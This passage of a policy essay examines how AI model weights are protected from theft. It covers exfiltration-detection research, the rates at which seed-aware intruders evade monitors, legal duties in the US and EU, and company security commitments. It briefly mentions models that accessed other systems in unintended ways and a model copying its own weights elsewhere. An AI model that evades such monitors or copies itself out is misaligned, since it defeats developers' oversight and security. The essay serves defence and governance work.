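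They calculate that, for a 1 TB model and "1000Gb" of traffic a day, this would increase the time needed to steal the weights from about one day to more than 200. "Gb" normally means gigabits, which are an eighth the size of gigabytes, but the one-day figure is correct only if the unit is gigabytes. The calculation also favors the intruder by assuming that every byte of ordinary traffic could carry a byte of stolen weights.

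The paper is less clear about false alarms. Its abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but a later passage gives 10⁻² per cent, which is a hundred times lower. With 500-token replies, the first rate would mean up to five wrongly flagged tokens per reply, and the second about one wrongly flagged token in every twenty replies. Either rate would keep a security team busy if it had to investigate every flag.

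The method detects theft but, as Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge, does not by itself prevent it. An intruder who doesn't care about being caught can send data as fast as the connection allows, and may finish before anyone responds. Adding an outbound limit is therefore a good idea, because it gives the security team time to act on an alarm. The check also depends on complete logs and an uncompromised second server, and it doesn't cover other routes out of the building, such as a developer's laptop.

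### Slow leaks

Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how many suspicious tokens should set off an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) addresses that problem. Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of both papers. The later paper first tests the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token in the most dangerous category. That rule raised an alarm in at least 98% of the honest streams of 250 replies, and it missed every leak by an intruder who didn't know the seed.

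Their alternative combines evidence from many replies. The developer first records how often honest replies contain mismatches, and how often these occur where one token was well ahead of the others, since rounding errors rarely overturn a clear lead. The monitor then keeps a running score that starts at 1 and triggers an alarm at 200. When such mismatches become more common than they should be, each new one multiplies the score by more than 1, and each reply without one multiplies it by less than 1.

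That threshold comes from a theorem that, if traffic is legitimate, a score of this kind has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 1 in 200 for the chance that the initial measurements were misleading, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%. The guarantee no longer holds if the prompts or the equipment change and the developer doesn't repeat the measurements. It also requires an initial period when the developer can be sure that nobody has broken in.

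The monitor caught every simulated leak by an intruder who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and gave no false alarms. Intruders who knew the seed were harder to catch. The monitor detected every leak of about 0.026 bits per token on one Qwen model but none at 0.030 on another, because the second model's replies contained more mismatches of the suspicious kind even without a leak.

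These undetected leaks are slower than the roughly 0.08 bits per token that the earlier ceiling implies, so the two papers are consistent. At 0.03 bits per token, sending a terabyte of weights would take more than 260 trillion tokens, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the remaining leaks may be slow enough to frustrate bulk theft but could still give away small secrets. One such secret might be the key to an encrypted backup of the weights, so a developer has to guard its backups and keys as carefully as the servers that run the model.

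### Access and know-how

All these defences look for a large file, or pieces of one, being sent out. They would not have stopped the group that got into Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly through an outside vendor, because neither an outbound limit nor a check of the replies would have flagged ordinary answers. RAND asks developers to review their vendors' security at SL2 and to hold suppliers to a standard that matches their own at SL3. Those rules might have helped, but RAND designed them to protect the weights and explicitly left the misuse of legitimate access for others to address.

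Someone with access to a model can also make something close to a copy through distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the existing one's answers. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods, and Rinberg and colleagues say it calls for entirely different defences, such as limits on how much each customer can ask.

The knowledge of how to build a model is even harder to contain. RAND observed that a model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into, is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", and that many more people need to know it. Limits on outgoing data will not prevent that. Thiergart and colleagues say their standard should also protect research and software, since a rival could use them to build a comparable model without stealing any weights. To protect what employees know, a company has to rely largely on vetting, monitoring and restrictions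 on what they do after they leave.

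## What companies promised and what laws came to require

Neither the United States nor the European Union has adopted FLI's watermark mandate. Both have tried to get developers to guard their model weights, first through promises and then through rules, some of which have lapsed. The table shows the status of the main promises and rules in early December 2026. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps used to train a model, and their number is a rough measure of its power.

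| Instrument | Status | Who is covered | Who checks, and what follows a breach | Duty to report stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Voluntary, no end date | 16 companies | Nobody named; no penalty | No |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Companies reported to the government; no penalty in the order itself | Not expressly |
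| Export rule on weights, January 2025 | Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 | Exporters of closed models above 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Department; export penalties | No general duty |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of models with "systemic risk", by default those above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission; up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, under the Code |
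| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; the weight-security duty applies only if revenue exceeds $500 million | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Only if someone dies or is injured |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California | A new state office and the attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Probably as in California |
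| White House Accord, 2026 | Voluntary | Six companies | Auditors whom the companies hire; no penalty | No |

The table has no column for weight watermarks because none of the seven requires one.

### The promises of 2023

In July 2023, three months after FLI's brief, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The third, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The companies agreed to limit access to the weights to people whose jobs required it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. Eight more companies made the same promise that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional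 Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined them in July 2024.

The companies' commitments already went further on prevention than FLI, which had asked for no access controls. But the commitments on particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then released, so they would not have covered LLaMA. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, noted that the commitments also did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

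The only watermarks in the commitments are for AI-generated audio and visual content, and they have to identify the service or model that made it.

### Federal rules that lapsed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, turned part of this into a legal duty. Developers of the largest models had to keep the government informed of who owned and possessed the weights, and to describe "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights". The order set no minimum standard, so a developer with poor security could comply by describing it accurately. The reports on possession might have revealed a theft, though the order did not expressly require developers to report one. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) recounts.

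A second federal rule was even shorter-lived. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the most powerful closed models to its export controls to keep them from foreign adversaries. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies. The rule also set security conditions for storing weights overseas. It did not apply to published weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

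In June 2026, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called this use of export controls unprecedented. The controls restricted who could use the models, which is separate from how well Anthropic guarded the weights.

Trump also signed an order that June setting up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. The administration did not publish the details. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), models under review will reportedly stay in high-security environments for 30 days, with detailed access logs and limits on employee access. These are sensible precautions against a leak during the review, but they don't address what happens to the weights before or after it.

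### The laws now in force

The broadest binding duty is in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, so the duty covers leaks by both recipients and intruders.

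The Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 makes the vague word "adequate" somewhat more definite. A company that signs the Code must state which attackers its defences should withstand, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders, which roughly matches RAND's SL3. It must also keep a register of every place where it stores the weights. The Code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must still show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

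The Code also comes closest to the "track" in FLI's heading. A signatory that suffers a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, must send the Commission's AI Office a first report within five days of finding out. The regulator then knows that a copy has been stolen, but the report may not identify who took it or where it is.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mainly on public disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law does not prescribe how strong the security should be, so a company can limit its obligations by promising less.

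California's reporting duty is oddly narrow. Theft of the weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Criminals could steal a developer's best model, and the developer would not have to report it to the state until someone had been hurt, when it would mostly be too late to warn anybody.

New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required companies to report a theft or inadvertent release of weights within 72 hours if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to replace much of the text with wording modelled on California's SB 53. The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline, but its definition of a reportable incident largely follows California's.

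Federal law could still override both state laws. The White House has proposed a national framework that would pre-empt state AI laws, but it had not become law when the policy database AGORA collected the text on 1 July (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

### What the leading companies now commit to

SB 53 lets developers decide how much security to have, so their own policies matter more. Anthropic used to make the firmest promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic was supposed to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time.

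Version 3.0, in early 2026, weakened this. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, explains the reasoning in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind less careful rivals. One affected measure is the RAND security level SL4, which Anthropic names in its recommendations for the industry, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He also reports that the policy became stricter about insiders. Anthropic's own security must now protect against them, and it recommends that the industry guard against everyone up to and including the chief executive.

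Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the separate chapter of industry-wide recommendations and provides for outside review of the company's periodic Risk Reports. According to Anthropic's change log, since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers. This is a real check on the company's account of its risks, though the company still writes the policy.

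Google DeepMind makes the most systematic use of RAND's scale. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind makes its adoption of these measures depend partly on what other developers do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists kinds of security controls that a model with "High" capability needs, such as access management and regular third-party audits, but doesn't name a RAND level.

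The three policies are therefore hard to rank. Anthropic and Google DeepMind name security levels that outsiders can test against, but Anthropic offers SL4 as advice to the industry and Google DeepMind presents its levels as recommendations. OpenAI words its controls more firmly but does not tie them to a public scale that shows which attackers they should stop. None of the three policies makes a weight watermark a condition of training or releasing a model.

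### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The companies are to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

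These controls have a different aim from the 2023 promises. They are meant to detect dangerous capabilities and to stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, after incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so. Mascellino's account includes no duty to protect weights from theft, mark them or report their loss. An employee who carried weights out on a disk would therefore not violate the Accord, though a model that copied its own weights onto somebody else's server presumably would.

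The signatories agreed on a schedule on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists three tasks for 31 December: forming the internal team, hiring the auditor and announcing a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. The schedule has no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* again describes controls on what models do, intended to ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

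Trump called the Accord morally binding. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies may define the scope of their own oversight. A company could therefore tell its auditor to examine how it protects its weights, and the January standards might include this, but the Accord gives the company no particular reason to do so.

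### FLI drops the watermark

FLI soon stopped asking for a mandatory mark. In September 2023 its director of policy wrote *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (Brakel, 2023) for the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. The paper still called for "Strong measures to prevent and track model leaks", nearly the same words as the heading of recommendation 5, but the measures were now "robust cybersecurity standards" and safeguards against threats from outside the companies. Brakel also proposed that governments promise protocols to prevent the theft of dangerous systems, and an immediate improvement in security at the leading companies.

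This added the security requirement missing from the April brief, but it included no method for "tracking" leaks. Strangely, the passage mentions only outside threats, although the White House commitments had already covered insiders.

The Future of Life Institute's *Turning Vision into Action*, a June 2024 paper for the US Senate, is far more detailed but does not revive the mandate either. Its section on watermarking concerns AI-generated content, and FLI cites research showing that determined adversaries can easily remove the marks. To control the models themselves, FLI relies mostly on export law and hardware. It asks Congress to let the Commerce Department control exports of advanced AI systems, and to require developers above certain thresholds to use chips that can prove their location and be switched off in an emergency. FLI also recommends that auditors who need full access to a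 model's weights work in rooms built to the standard for secret intelligence.

One of FLI's proposals in that paper, "attested provenance", resembles a mark. It uses secure chips to produce cryptographic proof that a given set of weights came from particular data, code and training. FLI wanted it mainly to stop developers from misreporting how they had trained a model. It could also help an owner show that a leaked file was its own, at least until someone altered the weights, but it would not show which recipient had leaked the file.

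The Senate paper also gives the kind of threshold the brief lacked. FLI suggested requiring an independent audit and a licence for any model that exceeded at least one of several limits, such as 10²⁵ training operations or 100 billion parameters. The July 2025 edition of FLI's AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their safety practices, included watermarking among its criteria, but this again meant marks in AI-generated content.

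Neither the summit proposals nor the Senate paper explains why FLI dropped the mandate. There is no good evidence that the April brief shaped any of the later rules. Brakel's document credits FLI's open letter with prompting Senate hearings and a formal reply from the European Parliament, but does not credit FLI with a rule on weights. The 2023 commitments are closer to what FLI asked for afterwards than to what it had asked for before, so any influence may have run from the commitments to FLI.

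### Whether to mandate security

The case for a mandate is that a developer bears only part of the harm from a leak. Suppose, with invented figures, that a security measure costs $50 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 10% to 5%. A theft would cost the company $400 million in lost business and everyone else $4 billion in damage.

Company's expected saving: 5% × $400 million = $20 million

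Everyone's expected saving: 5% × $4.4 billion = $220 million

The measure is well worth its cost to society as a whole, but a company that considered only its own costs and benefits would not adopt it. FLI made a related argument in the Senate paper, which blamed competition and the profit motive for making safety and security secondary.

Opponents can reply that developers already have strong reasons to protect their weights, which the 2023 commitments call "core intellectual property". That argument holds for theft by a commercial rival but is less convincing when the main victims would be people outside the company, as when criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals. Anthropic's change of policy also weakens the argument. If a company that takes security seriously says it can't adopt some measures unless its rivals do too, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds them all. Such a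 rule would not bind foreign rivals, however, and the companies might still worry about falling behind them.

Strict liability, which FLI favours for the most advanced systems, would be another way to close the gap. A developer that had to pay for harm done with stolen copies would take the whole $4.4 billion into account and choose its own defences. But a very dangerous model could cause more damage than the company could pay for, and liability would give the company no more reason to prevent damage worth a hundred times its assets than damage worth ten times.

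Security mandates have drawbacks, as some of RAND's experts warned. Researchers who can no longer open the weights freely will probably work more slowly, and smaller developers have less revenue to cover secure buildings and vetted staff. A detailed legal standard might also become outdated, since specialists still disagree about the highest levels of protection. These objections hardly apply to a watermark, which is cheap to insert but prevents much less.

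Open releases are the hardest case. Under FLI's Senate paper, publishing the weights of certain models would count as an export, so a developer might need a licence to give its model away. Government-approved testers would also examine open models before release, on the assumption that users will remove any safeguards. For developers whose business is publishing weights, this comes close to a ban on some releases. Even voluntary schemes can put them at a disadvantage. Fortune reports that companies working with open weights do not know whether they can submit models to the new federal review, and some fear customers will switch to closed models that look "government-approved".

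A rule can require developers to prevent theft of model weights and still let them publish those weights. The European Code exempts models weaker than those already available for download, and California's weight-security duty covers only unreleased weights. A rule against leaks can't settle whether a developer should be free to publish a very dangerous model.
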